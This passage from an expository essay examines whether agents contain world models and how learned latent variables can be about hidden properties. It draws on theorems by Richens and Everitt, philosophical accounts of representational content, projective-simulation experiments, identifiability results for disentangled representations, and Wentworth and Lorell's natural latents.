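The most demanding assumption is that the agent copes with interventions on every relevant variable, including those it cannot observe, and with every mixture of these interventions. Probably no person or machine is that robust. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with fewer of these shifts has learned part of the causal model, which seems plausible, but their theorem does not specify which part. They also assume that we can consult the agent's exact policy as often as we like. Levine lists as an open problem how many experiments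 we would need if we saw only one sampled action each time.

Later work has weakened the original proof's assumption about goals. In that proof, a goal such as "at most 70 successes in 100 attempts" can be met by an astronomical number of sequences. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) needs only goals that offer a choice of two sequences. Nayebi requires low regret only on average over the test goals, so an agent may do badly on some of them.

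Both also allow agents that randomise, which the 2025 theorem does not. This matters for the last row of the table, because an agent that tosses a coin to choose a button will pick the better one half the time, so its failure rate is at most 50% even if it knows nothing about cups. An agent that never randomises cannot use chance to limit its failure rate, so its choices are informative even when it fails 90% of the time. For agents that randomise, Cifuentes's theorem therefore applies only to failure rates below 50%.

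### When the agent cannot see everything

Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must learn if it cannot observe the full state of its environment. For example, two drivers may see the same temperature gauge reading, just below the red. One has just climbed a steep hill, and the other has been driving on a flat road with a stuck thermostat. Suppose that over the next ten minutes of flat driving, the gauge has a 10% chance of reaching the red for the first driver and a 90% chance for the second.

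Nayebi tests agents by asking them to bet on questions like this. An agent that remembered only the current reading would have to treat the two cases alike, so whatever it bet, it would be right half the time on average, while an agent that remembered the hill could be right 90% of the time. The first agent therefore falls 44% short of the best possible result. In general, if an agent's regret is low enough, its memory cannot merge many pairs of histories that call for opposite, confident bets.

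This requires less than a full model. An agent that bets "yes" may think the probability is 60% or 90%, and Nayebi proves that even perfect yes-or-no bets do not generally reveal which. To find out, we can let the agent choose between betting on the gauge and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. We then raise that chance until the agent switches to the lottery. The switching point reveals the agent's probability, just as the switch between treatments did.

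We recover a set of predictions about future observations this way. The set need not include a variable for the thermostat, because different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations. Cifuentes also extends the 2025 theorem to partly observed environments, again by querying the agent without looking inside it.

### A model in the behaviour or in the agent

Richens and Everitt conclude that an agent cannot control a system robustly unless it "understands" the system, by which they mean that it has learned a causal model of it. But they prove only that the model can be worked out from the agent's policy, its complete set of responses. Richens and colleagues say that their own theorem does not show that the agent uses the model, for instance to plan. Levine notes that Richens and Everitt's 2024 theorem does not establish whether the model is represented inside the agent.

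An agent that follows a lookup table could achieve every test goal as often as possible without ever calculating with a probability. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 possible transitions. If we test each one with 100 values of k, the table needs 200,000 entries for which button to press and another 400 for how to get from any state to any other. We could recover all 2,000 probabilities to within about 0.01, even though none of the entries is a probability. Whoever filled in the table must have known the probabilities or found the best choices by experiment, much as the programmers of Block's machine thought of its puns.

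A theorem that requires agents to handle fewer goals covers more agents, but its test is easier to pass from memory. The number of goals up to a given depth grows doubly exponentially with the depth, as Cifuentes notes, and no real agent could store an answer for each. Success on all of them would be strong evidence that an agent computes its answers from something much more compact. But this conclusion depends on the limits of memory, which are not part of the theorems.

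A change in the environment can also help show whether an agent uses a model or a table. Suppose the robot's grip wears out and its chance of picking up the cup falls from 0.7 to 0.5. The table now has 20 wrong entries about this outcome alone, for values of k from 50 to 69, and correcting one does not correct the others. An agent that works out its choices from a stored probability only has to revise that number. So an agent is probably using a model if, after a few failed attempts, it changes all the related choices together, including ones it has not practised.

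An agent can also have an accurate model that the theorems do not detect. If it plans badly, it may fail too often to meet their conditions, like the person who has Newton's law of gravitation in their head but commonly misapplies it. Richens and colleagues suggest a variant in which the agent only has to act well by the standards of its own model. The same algorithm then recovers the agent's estimates of the probabilities, whether or not they are correct. This variant assumes that the agent has a model, so we cannot use it to find out whether the agent has one.

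## Latent variables as what learned representations are about

Suppose an agent in the object world has an internal state that becomes active for exactly the nine heaviest of the 27 objects, which are also the nine that stretch the spring furthest. We can decide whether the state is about mass or stretch by asking what would make it wrong. With a weaker spring, a light object may stretch it as far as a heavy one stretched the original. If the state then becomes active for the light object, it is wrong if it is about mass but correct if it is about stretch.

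Nicholas Shea describes the problem of content as explaining how states of brains or artificial systems can be about anything outside themselves (cited in Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya, 2022, *What does it mean to represent?*). *Use and usability* (2026) uses "internal state" for anything we can measure inside a system, whether or not it has content. Every learner has internal states, but the latent-variable definition requires some of them to stand for hidden variables, so it needs an account of content.

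### From observation to hidden value

Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya use the example of someone who mistakes a piece of rope for a snake. On the latent-variable account, the person starts with a *generative model*, a probability model of how hidden things produce observations. Suppose that, in this model, 30% of the long, thin things on a path are snakes and 70% are ropes, and that at dusk 80% of snakes and 20% of ropes look dark and coiled.

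The person then infers the hidden value from the observation. Out of 100 such things, 24 snakes and 14 ropes look dark and coiled, so the probability that a dark, coiled thing is a snake is 24/38, or 63%. People rarely make this inference deliberately. Hermann von Helmholtz proposed in the nineteenth century that perception depends on mostly unconscious inferences.

Finally, the person enters an internal state that guides what they do next. Its content is the inferred value, "snake". The state lets them expect things they have not observed, such as that the object could bite, so they walk around it.

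Having one state for the hidden value also saves connections. If an agent knows 20 facts about snakes and any of them should bring any other to mind, linking them all directly takes about 20² = 400 connections. Linking each fact to a single "snake" state and back takes 40.

However, the calculation doesn't determine that the state is about snakes, since the same percentages could describe poisonous and edible mushrooms. Wiese (2017), in *What are the contents of representations in predictive processing?*, distinguishes a state's mathematical content, such as a probability of 63%, from its cognitive content, such as a snake on the path. Predictive processing is the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its errors. *Moderate Predictive Processing* argues that this theory alone doesn't determine what the brain's models are about. Something else must connect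 the variable in the model to snakes.

### A rope taken for a snake

The simplest proposal, that a state is about whatever reliably causes it, has trouble explaining error. Ropes at dusk also reliably cause the "snake" state, so on this proposal the state is about "snakes or ropes at dusk", and the person on the path has made no mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) credits to Jerry Fodor. Correlation also occurs without representation, as when smoke is good evidence of fire without being about fire.

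Ruth Millikan's *teleosemantics* ties content to biological function instead. According to *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026), a state has content on this view only if the mechanism that produces it has the right history of selection and the rest of the system uses the state in the right way. If natural selection favoured a mechanism because it helped our ancestors avoid snakes, its function is to detect snakes. When a rope triggers it, the mechanism malfunctions, so the person is mistaken, as we wanted. Some versions use an individual's learning history in the same way.

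Functions can be hard to determine, though. A frog has neurons that respond to flies and also to black dots on a screen. Selection may have favoured them for detecting flies, or for detecting small dark moving things, which were nearly always flies. Pesonen (2026), in *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, reports that teleosemantics still has trouble with such cases after decades of work. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya object that selection history lies outside the agent, so it cannot influence what the agent does now, and only an outside observer could use it to identify a mistake.

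Kiefer and Hohwy (2017), in *Content and misrepresentation in hierarchical generative models*, defend a third account, based on structural resemblance. An agent's generative model as a whole resembles the causal structure of an environment, much as a map resembles a town, and each part of the model gets its content from its place in the whole. The "snake" state is linked to states for moving and biting, just as snakes are linked to moving and biting. Its content does not depend on what triggers it, so the account allows for mistakes and for imaginary snakes. Since any two things resemble each other in some way, Kiefer and Hohwy also require that the agent exploit the resemblance to succeed at something.

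The object world shows a limit of this account. Mass, charge and size play exactly parallel roles there, so an agent's model would fit the environment just as well if we took its "mass" variable to stand for charge and its "charge" variable for mass. We can rule this out because the "mass" variable is connected to what the agent does with the spring. Kiefer and Hohwy regard such correlations as useful evidence of content rather than part of what determines it, but in a world this symmetrical the correlations apparently have to help determine it.

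Kiefer and Hohwy also propose a measure of error. Exact inference is often too slow, so a brain or machine has to rely on a quicker estimate. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives, in bits, how far this estimate is from the probabilities implied by the agent's own model. If the person on the path puts the chance of a snake at 90% when their model implies 63%, the divergence is 0.27 bits. Suppose they prod the object and it stays still, as a snake does only one time in ten. Their model now implies 15%, and if they still put the chance at 90%, the divergence is about 2 bits.

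But someone who estimated 63% at the start would have a divergence of zero, even though the object is a rope. They would have reasoned perfectly from their model but would still be wrong to conclude that it is a snake. Kiefer and Hohwy therefore discuss a separate measure of whether the representation matches the facts.

Pesonen doubts that content requires accurate reference. On this pragmatist view, a model represents something if it supports inferences that are adequate for some purpose, even if the model is literally false. Treating an occasional rope as a snake may be adequate for avoiding bites, but not for finding something to tie up a boat. This view fits how scientists use idealised models, but it makes error relative to a purpose, whereas we would ordinarily say that someone who took a rope for a snake was wrong whatever they wanted it for.

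### Agents with and without a middle layer

Ried and colleagues tested whether a simple agent could form states for the hidden variables of the object world. Their agents use *projective simulation*, a design in which memory is a network of units called clips. Each object and each of the 18 possible predictions has its own clip. To make a prediction, the agent takes a random walk through the network from the object's clip to a prediction's clip. Every connection has a weight that starts at 1. The chance of following a connection is its weight divided by the total weight of all connections leaving the same clip. A correct prediction adds to the weights of the connections just used, and the weights of unused connections drift back towards 1.

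In the two-layer agents, the 27 object clips connect directly to the 18 prediction clips, which amounts to a lookup table. The three-layer agents have nine more clips in between, which Ried and colleagues call *labels*, and every walk passes through exactly one of them. The labels have no meaning at first, but the 27 objects have to share them.

An ideal three-layer agent would send a heavy, positive, small object to each of three labels a third of the time. All nine heavy objects would share one of these labels, which would lead only to the two predictions correct for heavy objects, one about the spring and one about the blow. The other two labels would do the same for positive charge and small size. Together, the three labels would lead to all six correct predictions for this object and no others.

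Agents could also earn rewards by finding one correct prediction for each object and repeating it forever. Ried and colleagues prevent this with a *boredom* rule. An experiment becomes boring for a given object once the agent strongly favours one outcome. If a walk ends in a prediction about a boring experiment, the agent discards the prediction and restarts the walk. The rule lapses when all six experiments are boring.

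After five million rounds of practice, the three-layer agents predicted correctly at least 90% of the time. The two-layer agents reached about 90% within 10,000 rounds. Memorising is much faster if the only aim is to predict outcomes for these 27 objects.

### Reading variables off the weights

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) suggests that a state's causal role sometimes captures its content well. Ried and colleagues look for the labels' roles in two separate parts of the network.

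One procedure uses the connections from objects to labels. A variable such as mass gives every object exactly one value, so a set of labels can stand for a variable only if every object has one label in the set, and no more than one. The set "heavy, medium, light" passes. The set "heavy, positive, small" fails, because some objects have two of these labels and others have none. The procedure scores every possible set in two ways, averaging over the objects:

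- *Exhaustivity* is the logarithm of the highest probability of reaching a label in the set, divided by the highest probability of reaching one outside it. It is 0 for an ideal variable and negative if objects lack a label in the set.
- *Exclusivity* is the logarithm of the highest probability within the set divided by the second highest. It is close to 0 if objects have two labels in the set, and grows without limit for an ideal variable.

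The other procedure uses the connections from labels to predictions to measure how certain each label makes the outcome of each experiment. The label "heavy" makes the results for the spring and the blow nearly certain, but makes the compass result little more certain. If the same labels make the outcomes of two experiments nearly certain, the procedure assigns both experiments to one variable and treats those labels as the variable's values.

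| Quantity | True value | Average for 20 agents (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Values per variable, from object–label weights | 3 | 3.03 ± 0.19 |
| Hidden variables | 3 | 3.00 ± 0.32 |
| Experiments per variable | 2 | 2.05 ± 0.30 |
| Values per variable, from label–prediction weights | 3 | 2.73 ± 0.29 |
| Labels that stand for a value | 9 | 7.65 ± 0.57 |

In the agent that Ried and colleagues describe in detail, the second procedure found all three variables. The first procedure clearly picked out the same sets of labels for two of the variables but missed the third. The last row of the table also shows that the structure was usually incomplete, because one or two of the nine values had no label of their own.

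Ried and colleagues gave the agents some help: there were nine labels, exactly the number of values to be found, and the boredom rule uses information about which predictions belong to the same experiment. In preliminary tests, having fewer labels seriously hindered the agents, while having more slowed them only slightly. Nobody told the agents which objects should share a label or which labels belonged together, so finding the three variables still counts as a discovery.

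To test whether the labels were useful, Ried and colleagues withheld all feedback on one combination of object and experiment. Suppose the combination is object 14 and the spring. A three-layer agent can learn from the blow that object 14 belongs with the heavy objects, and can learn from other objects in that group that heavy objects stretch the spring far. Three-layer agents predicted the withheld result correctly 69% of the time (standard deviation 25 percentage points), while two-layer agents stayed at the chance level of one in three.

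A two-layer agent could not have done better, because nothing it learns about one object affects its predictions for another. The comparison therefore shows that sharing labels helps, but not that the labels must form clean variables. The wide spread among the three-layer agents makes this testable, because if clean variables are what matters, the agents with the clearest ones should also have predicted the withheld result best. Ried and colleagues note that neural networks often generalise well without easily identifiable concepts, so this kind of abstraction is not necessary for success in new cases.

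They also consider whether their agents satisfy Gareth Evans's *generality constraint*, which says that anyone who has the concept "red" must be able to apply it to a van, a house or a guitar, not only to one particular car. They cite Peter Carruthers's example of the Australian digger wasp, which measures its sand towers with its body but does not use length flexibly enough to have a concept of it. The label "heavy" comes closer to satisfying the constraint, because it applies to objects of every charge and size. But the agent can combine it only with the predictions it was built to make, so it satisfies the constraint only in part.

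### Why one experiment is not enough

If the spring were the only test of mass, the label "heavy" would apply to exactly the objects that stretch it far and would lead to no other prediction. Ried and colleagues say that such a label would merely copy the outcome. We would have no reason to say it was about mass, and it would save no bits, as the earlier count showed.

A second experiment can show that the label is wrong even though the reading is accurate. Suppose the weaker spring makes a light object look heavy. An agent that also hits the object will see it move off faster than a heavy object should. The label must therefore be wrong about something other than the reading, namely a property of the object that affects both the spring reading and how fast the object moves when hit.

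A sceptic could reply that the label is about the pair of outcomes, "stretches the spring far and moves slowly when hit", rather than a further property that explains them. A third experiment, using a balance that is new to the agent, would help test this. If the label is a variable that the agent can connect to new experiments, the agent should need to weigh only three objects, one of each mass, to predict the results for the other 24. An agent that had only stored pairs of outcomes would have no reason to expect the balance results to follow the same grouping.

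### Errors the system can find for itself

Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya propose that a state is supposed to indicate snakes, for a given system, to the extent that the system itself can detect when it has applied the state wrongly. The person on the path meets this condition because they expect a snake to have scales and be able to move, and they can find out that the rope has no scales and cannot move.

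They work the idea out for salt. A system's concept of salt consists of patterns such as "looking, white", "tasting, salty" and "ate, too much, thirsty". If part of a pattern is present, the rest should be too. The system may conclude that something is salt if three conditions hold:

- at least one pattern is complete;
- no pattern is partly present with an expected element missing;
- nothing unexpected happens, such as the grains catching fire.

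It may therefore call some white grains salt on sight. If it then tastes them and they are not salty, the second pattern is broken and it should drop the hypothesis. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya simulate a small neural circuit that distinguishes salt from sugar in this way. Some of its units respond when an expected element is missing, and others when an unexpected one appears.

This criterion is strict. Suppose a neural network has learned to classify faces as old by their wrinkles and long ear lobes. If it classifies a young face with painted wrinkles as old, Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya say it has made no mistake from its own point of view, because the wrinkles it detected were there. They deny that feed-forward networks, which simply turn an input into an output, have representations in the full sense. Bayesian inference isn't enough either. If an agent only ever looks at a red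 ball and a green ball and infers which one it is seeing, "ball A" is just another name for redness. The hidden value must also have consequences that the agent has not yet observed, which is another form of the requirement for a second experiment.

The three-layer agents meet this requirement, but apparently not the full criterion. Each round ends after the agent makes one prediction about an object. If the prediction fails, the agent may have given the object the wrong label or drawn the wrong prediction from the right label, and it cannot tell which. It never compares what the spring and the blow imply about the same object. Over many rounds it corrects its habits, but it does not discover that an object it took to be heavy is light.

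Self-correction does not fully solve the disjunction problem. Potassium chloride, a salt substitute, is also white and tastes salty. A system whose concept consists of only those two patterns could never discover that potassium chloride is not table salt, so on this criterion its state is about anything white and salty. More patterns would narrow the content, but another substance might still pass every test the system has. That seems acceptable if content can be more or less precise, as a chemist's concept of salt is more precise than a cook's.

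### Are latent variables real?

Mass exists whether or not anyone weighs anything. It is less clear that the same is true of intelligence or extraversion, which psychologists measure through people's answers to many questions. In the standard model, a latent variable explains why the answers are correlated. Among people with the same value of the variable, the answers are statistically independent. Charles Spearman used this idea for intelligence tests in 1904. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, ask what such a variable is, and compare three views:

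- *Operationalism*: it is nothing more than a weighted sum of the scores.
- *Constructivism*: it is a fiction that people construct, and the model only has to fit the observations.
- *Realism*: it exists independently of the test, and differences in it cause differences in the answers.

Borsboom and colleagues reject operationalism because it implies that every set of questions measures a different variable. Adaptive tests, which give people different questions to measure the same ability, would then make no sense.

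Their main argument for realism concerns error. Suppose John scores higher than Jane on an intelligence test. The theory behind the test lets us calculate the probability that Jane is nevertheless more intelligent. That probability makes sense only if one of them really is more intelligent, since "there must be something to be wrong about". Similarly, the person on the path can be mistaken only because the object really is a rope.

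The argument shows that people who use these models in the usual way are committed to realism, but not that any particular variable exists. Borsboom and colleagues emphasise that a good fit does not show this either. If people toss coins and we treat the results as answers to test questions, the data perfectly fit the Rasch model, a standard model of ability, even though nobody has an ability to toss heads. A good fit also does not determine the form of the variable. A model with five continuous personality factors and a model with six distinct types of person can produce the same averages, variances and correlations.

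A constructivist could use the self-correction criterion to say that John's score is wrong if further testing would reverse it. This covers most of the errors that concern psychologists, but not a bias that affects every question anyone could devise. A constructivist might deny that such a bias is an error. Psychologists are still divided. Replication Index's *Attack on the Pseudometricians* (2024) criticizes a "latent variable phobia" in the field and cites a 2023 article in which the personality psychologist Revelle compared latent variables to the Easter bunny.

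Borsboom and colleagues also argue that a real variable may explain differences between people without explaining what happens within any of them. With the standard model, we can say that Einstein would score higher than John because he is more intelligent, but not what would happen if Einstein's own intelligence changed, because the data come from comparing people at a single time. With height, we do know what a change within one person would do, since Einstein in platform shoes can reach the same shelves as a taller person. Weinberger replied in 2015 that a latent variable can be a cause only if it acts within individuals. In his response, *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015), Borsboom credits this argument with spelling out the strong assumptions behind such models.

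The agents in the object world also learn the effects of mass only by comparing different objects, because each object's mass never changes. An agent can predict what would happen if object 14 became heavier only by assuming that it would behave like the objects that are already heavy. This assumption is correct for mass, but nothing in the agent's experience tests it.

### Summaries and causes

Some latent variables summarise observations without causing them. Borsboom and colleagues contrast dominance with socioeconomic status. In the usual model, being dominant makes people more likely to say that they would make good military leaders. A pay rise increases someone's socioeconomic status, but is not caused by it. Psychologists call the first kind of model *reflective* and the second *formative*.

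The blog post *z is not the cause of x* argues that the latent variables in machine learning, usually written z, are never causes of the data x. Its author had studied variational autoencoders, neural networks that learn to generate data from a few hidden variables, and concluded that such a network could fit the data arbitrarily well without its hidden variables meaning anything. The author compares z to an object's centre of mass, which summarises the positions of all its particles. Nothing special need exist at that point, and the particles are what act on other things. Similarly, a program that recognises handwritten digits does not model the writer's hand, the ink or the scanner, although these produced the image.

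The statistician Radford Neal replied in the comments with the example of a video camera pointed at a moving object. If z is the object's position, orientation and velocity, treating z as the cause of the image is useful. We can predict the next z from the present one, but not the next image from the present image alone, because a still image does not show velocity. The author answered that the physical state of the object causes the image and z is only an abstract description of this state.

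This answer sets a very high standard for causes. If we push the object left, its image moves left, so by Woodward's test its position is a cause of the image, even though position is also a summary of where the particles are. But the post is right that the mathematics of a latent variable model doesn't guarantee that its latent variables are causes. The same equations can describe the position of an object, an ability to toss heads or a variable that corresponds to nothing outside the network.

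The latent-variable definition must therefore require that an agent's states stand for variables in the environment, not just in the agent's model. We can check this in the object world because Ried and colleagues gave its objects mass, charge and size. In most other environments, nobody has a list of the hidden variables, and several different sets may fit the data equally well.

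## When different learners arrive at the same latent variables

In a hypothetical collection of rectangles, height and width vary independently, and their logarithms follow Gaussian distributions (bell curves) with the same spread. One agent describes the rectangles with two latent variables, height and width. Another uses area and elongation, the ratio of height to width. Logarithms turn multiplication and division into addition and subtraction, so log area is the sum of log height and log width, and log elongation is their difference. On a plot of log height against log width, the rectangles form a round cloud, and the second agent has in effect rotated the axes by 45 degrees.

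A round Gaussian cloud looks the same from every angle, so area and elongation are also independent and Gaussian. The two agents assign the same probability to any set of rectangles, so they need the same number of bits to encode it, and more rectangles will never provide evidence for one agent over the other. Rotating the axes by any other angle would fit the data equally well, so no one can tell from the data which two factors are the real ones.

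Two theories can make exactly the same testable predictions with completely different internal structures, a general problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine discussed in 1975. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that learners nevertheless seem to agree a good deal in practice. Babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have mostly worked out the possible meanings before they heard it.

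### What unlabelled data leave open

A representation is *disentangled* if each of its variables follows just one of the true factors. Locatello and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that no method can guarantee a disentangled representation for arbitrary data from observations alone. For any set of two or more independent, continuous factors, they construct a second set with exactly the same distribution, in which every factor depends on all the original ones. Either set could have produced the observations, so a method that disentangles one set must fail on the other.

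The original factors don't have to be Gaussian. Suppose there are two, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that their values are 0.9 and 0.5. The construction has three steps:

1. Replace each value with the Gaussian value at the same percentile, which gives 1.28 and 0.
2. Turn the axes by 45 degrees, which gives 0.91 and 0.91.
3. Convert back to percentiles, which gives 0.82 and 0.82.

The new factors are again independent and evenly spread, but a change in either old factor changes both new ones.

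Locatello and colleagues also trained 12,600 neural networks on seven image datasets, using six methods, six settings for each method and 50 random seeds. On average, the method explained 37% of the variance in how disentangled the learned variables were. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. So two networks trained with the same method, setting and data could learn quite different variables. The researchers found no score that reliably identified the good runs without access to the true factors.

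The theorem does not rule out success on real data, which may have structure that a learner can exploit. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains that some models may naturally recover the true factors. But the learner then depends on its assumption about the data being correct.

### Assumptions that fix the variables

Some differences between learners don't matter. Kori and Russo give the example of a robot that can store a red block in slot 1 and a blue block in slot 2, or the other way round. They call a class of models *identifiable up to equivalence* if any two models that imply the same data differ only in such harmless ways. For the rectangles, we would ignore differences in the order, sign and scale of the variables, but not a 45-degree rotation.

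One way to fix the axes is to assume that the factors aren't Gaussian. If log height and log width are each spread evenly between −1 and 1, the cloud is a square, and we can see when it has been rotated. The largest possible rectangle has both values at 1, so it must have equal sides. Area therefore carries information about elongation, and an agent that requires independent variables must go back to height and width. *Independent component analysis* (ICA) uses this idea. It works if the observations are linear combinations of the factors and at most one factor is Gaussian.

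Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that independence is no longer enough to identify the factors if the observations can be any smooth function of them. Researchers then have to restrict the function or find more information. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) proves that a geometric constraint on the function restores identifiability if at most one factor is Gaussian.

Manring and Huang (2026), in *Kinks vs. Smoothness*, use factors whose distribution has a kink, such as the Laplace distribution, which rises to a sharp point in the middle. They require the function to be *real analytic*, meaning that a Taylor series describes it exactly around each point. Such a function is too smooth to create or remove a kink, so any translation between two learners' variables must map kinks onto kinks. Manring and Huang prove that this leaves only the order, the signs and a constant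 shift undecided. Locatello's construction fails here because turning a Laplace distribution into a Gaussian one requires a function that isn't analytic. However, on a bounded range, an analytic function can approximate an excluded one as closely as we like, so some distributions that are identifiable in theory are not identifiable in practice.

Side information can also fix the axes. Suppose the rectangles come in two labelled batches. Log height and log width vary equally in the first, but log height has twice the standard deviation of log width in the second. Height and width are independent in both batches, while area and elongation have a correlation of 0.6 in the second. *Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories* (2026) says such a label breaks the rotational symmetry. Khemakhem and colleagues proved in 2020 that labels can do this even when the observations are a nonlinear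 function of the factors. The batches have to differ in enough ways, as *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) notes, and each learner may still measure a factor on its own scale. In *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, Zheng and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result without assuming a particular family of distributions. If the classes of data differ too little to fix every hidden concept, their theory still guarantees that some are fixed.

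A learner can also use the pattern of which observations depend on which variables. In the object world, we could number the values of mass and charge 0, 1 and 2, and replace charge with the remainder when we divide mass plus charge by 3. Like charge, this new variable takes each of its values for nine objects and is independent of mass. But the compass result now depends on both mass and the new variable, instead of on charge alone. By the earlier count, the rules for the two charge experiments would take about 23 more bits, so the MDL rule prefers charge. But for the rectangles, description length gave no reason to choose.

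*Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) proves that such patterns can also determine continuous latent variables. One of its conditions applies to a set of observables that together depend on every latent variable. If removing one observable would leave exactly one latent variable with no influence on the remaining observables, the data determine that variable. In the object world, the spring, the test charge and the grasp meet this condition, because without the spring, no observable in the set would depend on mass.

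Hidden variables often influence one another, so they may not be independent. *Causal representation learning* tries to recover both the variables and the causal links between them, usually from interventions or from several environments. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, data from several environments determine the whole causal graph. Each recovered variable may still mix the true one with a limited set of others, which depends on the graph. An agent could therefore learn the whole graph without fully separating the variables in it. *Disentangling Continuous-Time Latent Dynamics* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies hidden variables that change continuously over time, using environments in which random noise disturbs the variables to different degrees.

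Learners may also agree because they learn in the same way. Ziyin and Chuang study deep linear networks, a simplified kind of neural network, trained by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a network in small steps to reduce its error. They prove that two such networks learn the same representation up to a rotation, even if they differ in size and train on different data. Most of the solutions with the lowest error lack this property, so the agreement comes from the training method. But two networks that match up to a rotation can still use different variables, since height and width also differ from area and elongation only by a rotation.

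### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell ask a different question. Instead of asking whether a learner finds the true variables, they ask when one agent can be sure that its latent variable is a function of another agent's. Their two agents, Alice and Bob, have different generative models of two observables, X₁ and X₂, which might be two distant regions of the same gas. They agree exactly on the probability of everything they could observe, but they may explain it with different latent variables. Two conditions matter:

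- *Mediation*: given the latent variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so it accounts for everything they have in common.
- *Redundancy*: X₁ alone determines the latent variable, and so does X₂ alone.

A *natural latent* meets both conditions, and the temperature of a gas comes close. Once we know the temperature, learning the exact state of the molecules in one region gives us almost no information about a distant region. We can also measure the temperature accurately in either region.

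The main theorem is that any variable M that meets the mediation condition determines any variable R that meets the redundancy condition. We can work out R from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and the two answers always agree. Given M, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two answers are independent too. If R could still take more than one value, independent answers would sometimes disagree. With two equally likely values, for example, they would disagree half the time. But they never disagree, so R can have only one value once we know M.

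The theorem also holds approximately. The mediation error is the information, in bits, that X₁ and X₂ still share once we know M. The two redundancy errors are the uncertainty about R that remains after we see only X₁ and the uncertainty that remains after we see only X₂. Once we know M, the remaining uncertainty about R is at most the sum of these three errors.

If Alice's latent variable is natural, it meets the redundancy condition. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Bob's variable meets the mediation condition, so Bob's variable, whatever it is, determines Alice's. If Bob's is natural too, each is a function of the other.

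They also prove the converse, assuming that Alice's variable is a mediator as well. Bob might use X₁ itself as his latent variable, because once we know X₁, we can learn nothing more about it from X₂. He might equally use X₂. For Alice's variable to be a function of Bob's in both cases, each observable alone must determine it. So natural latents are the only ones that Alice can be sure of translating when she knows nothing more about Bob's model.

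Wentworth and Lorell suggest that agents with different concepts could use natural latents as the meanings of shared words. A scientist could also use them to check whether a concept is likely to survive in later theories, as long as the current theory makes correct predictions about the two observables. But the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists. The agents would still have to find out which words refer to which variables, and the translation might be very hard to compute.

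In the object world, mass is an exact natural latent for the spring and the blow, because either result reveals the mass and the mass fixes both results. The spring and the compass share no information, so their only natural latent is a constant. The conditions therefore group the experiments correctly without reference to mass or charge. But an agent could also use an object's number as its latent variable, as a lookup table in effect does. The number also mediates between the two results, and it determines the mass, so the theorem doesn't distinguish an agent that has a state for mass from one that has memorised the table.

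The theorem doesn't settle the dispute about the rectangles either. If X₁ and X₂ are two photographs of the same rectangle, height and width together form a natural latent, and so do area and elongation together. Each pair can be calculated from the other, so they are equivalent under the theorem. To single out height, the agents need observables that have no other information in common, such as two side views that show the rectangle's height but not its width.

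### A biased coin

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol has a coin and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes whether most were heads, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias is an exact mediator between the two batches because the flips are independent once we know the bias.

The majority is nearly redundant. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, both batches will almost certainly have a majority of heads, but if it lands heads 51% of the time, the majorities will differ in nearly 40% of cases. Averaged over all biases, seeing one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. The average is this small because there is substantial uncertainty only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. Such biases make up 6% of the range, and the uncertainty there is roughly 1 bit.

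By the theorem, the bias determines the majority in the first batch to within about 0.12 bits, or twice 0.058. We can halve this bound because the first batch determines its own majority exactly and only the second batch contributes an error. The true figure is about 0.041 bits, which is fairly close to the halved bound.

The majority is a poor mediator, so it isn't a natural latent. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the majority accounts for less than one bit. Wentworth and Lorell expect the bias to be an approximate natural latent, since each batch gives nearly the same estimate of it. But no finite number of flips determines the bias exactly, so we have to choose how precisely to state it.

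| Latent variable | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Which half of the range the bias is in | 2.9 | 0.04 |
| Which tenth of the range | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Which hundredth of the range | under 0.1 | 2.3 |

Greater precision reduces the mediation error but increases the redundancy error, and no row has small values for both. More flips would not fix this, because the batches would then also share finer details of the bias. So even this simple case meets the conditions only loosely.

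### Limits of the theorem

Exact natural latents are rare. In the earlier example, X and Y are each 0 or 1 and match nine times in ten. An exact natural latent would have to be a function of X that always equals some function of Y. When Y is 0, X can be either 0 or 1, so the function of X must have the same value in both cases. The same reasoning applies to the function of Y, so both functions must be constant.

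*Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) notes that the *Gács–Körner common information* of two variables, the information that either variable can determine alone, can be far smaller than their mutual information, the amount that one reveals about the other. Here the mutual information is 0.53 bits and the common information is zero. If Alice thinks a hidden Z causes both variables and Bob uses X itself as his latent variable, they agree about every observation, but Bob cannot recover Z exactly because X leaves 0.3 bits of uncertainty about it.

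The theorem about translation also assumes that the agents agree exactly about the observables, and its conclusion can fail badly if they agree only roughly. Suppose Alice thinks that one time in a thousand, two screens will show the same random string of a million bits, and that otherwise both will stay blank. Bob thinks they will always stay blank. Their probabilities for any event differ by at most 0.001, but Alice's latent variable contains about 1,000 bits on average, and Bob needs no latent variable at all. This matters for real learners, who rarely agree exactly, and especially when one knows much more than the other.

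### A withdrawn proof and its replacement

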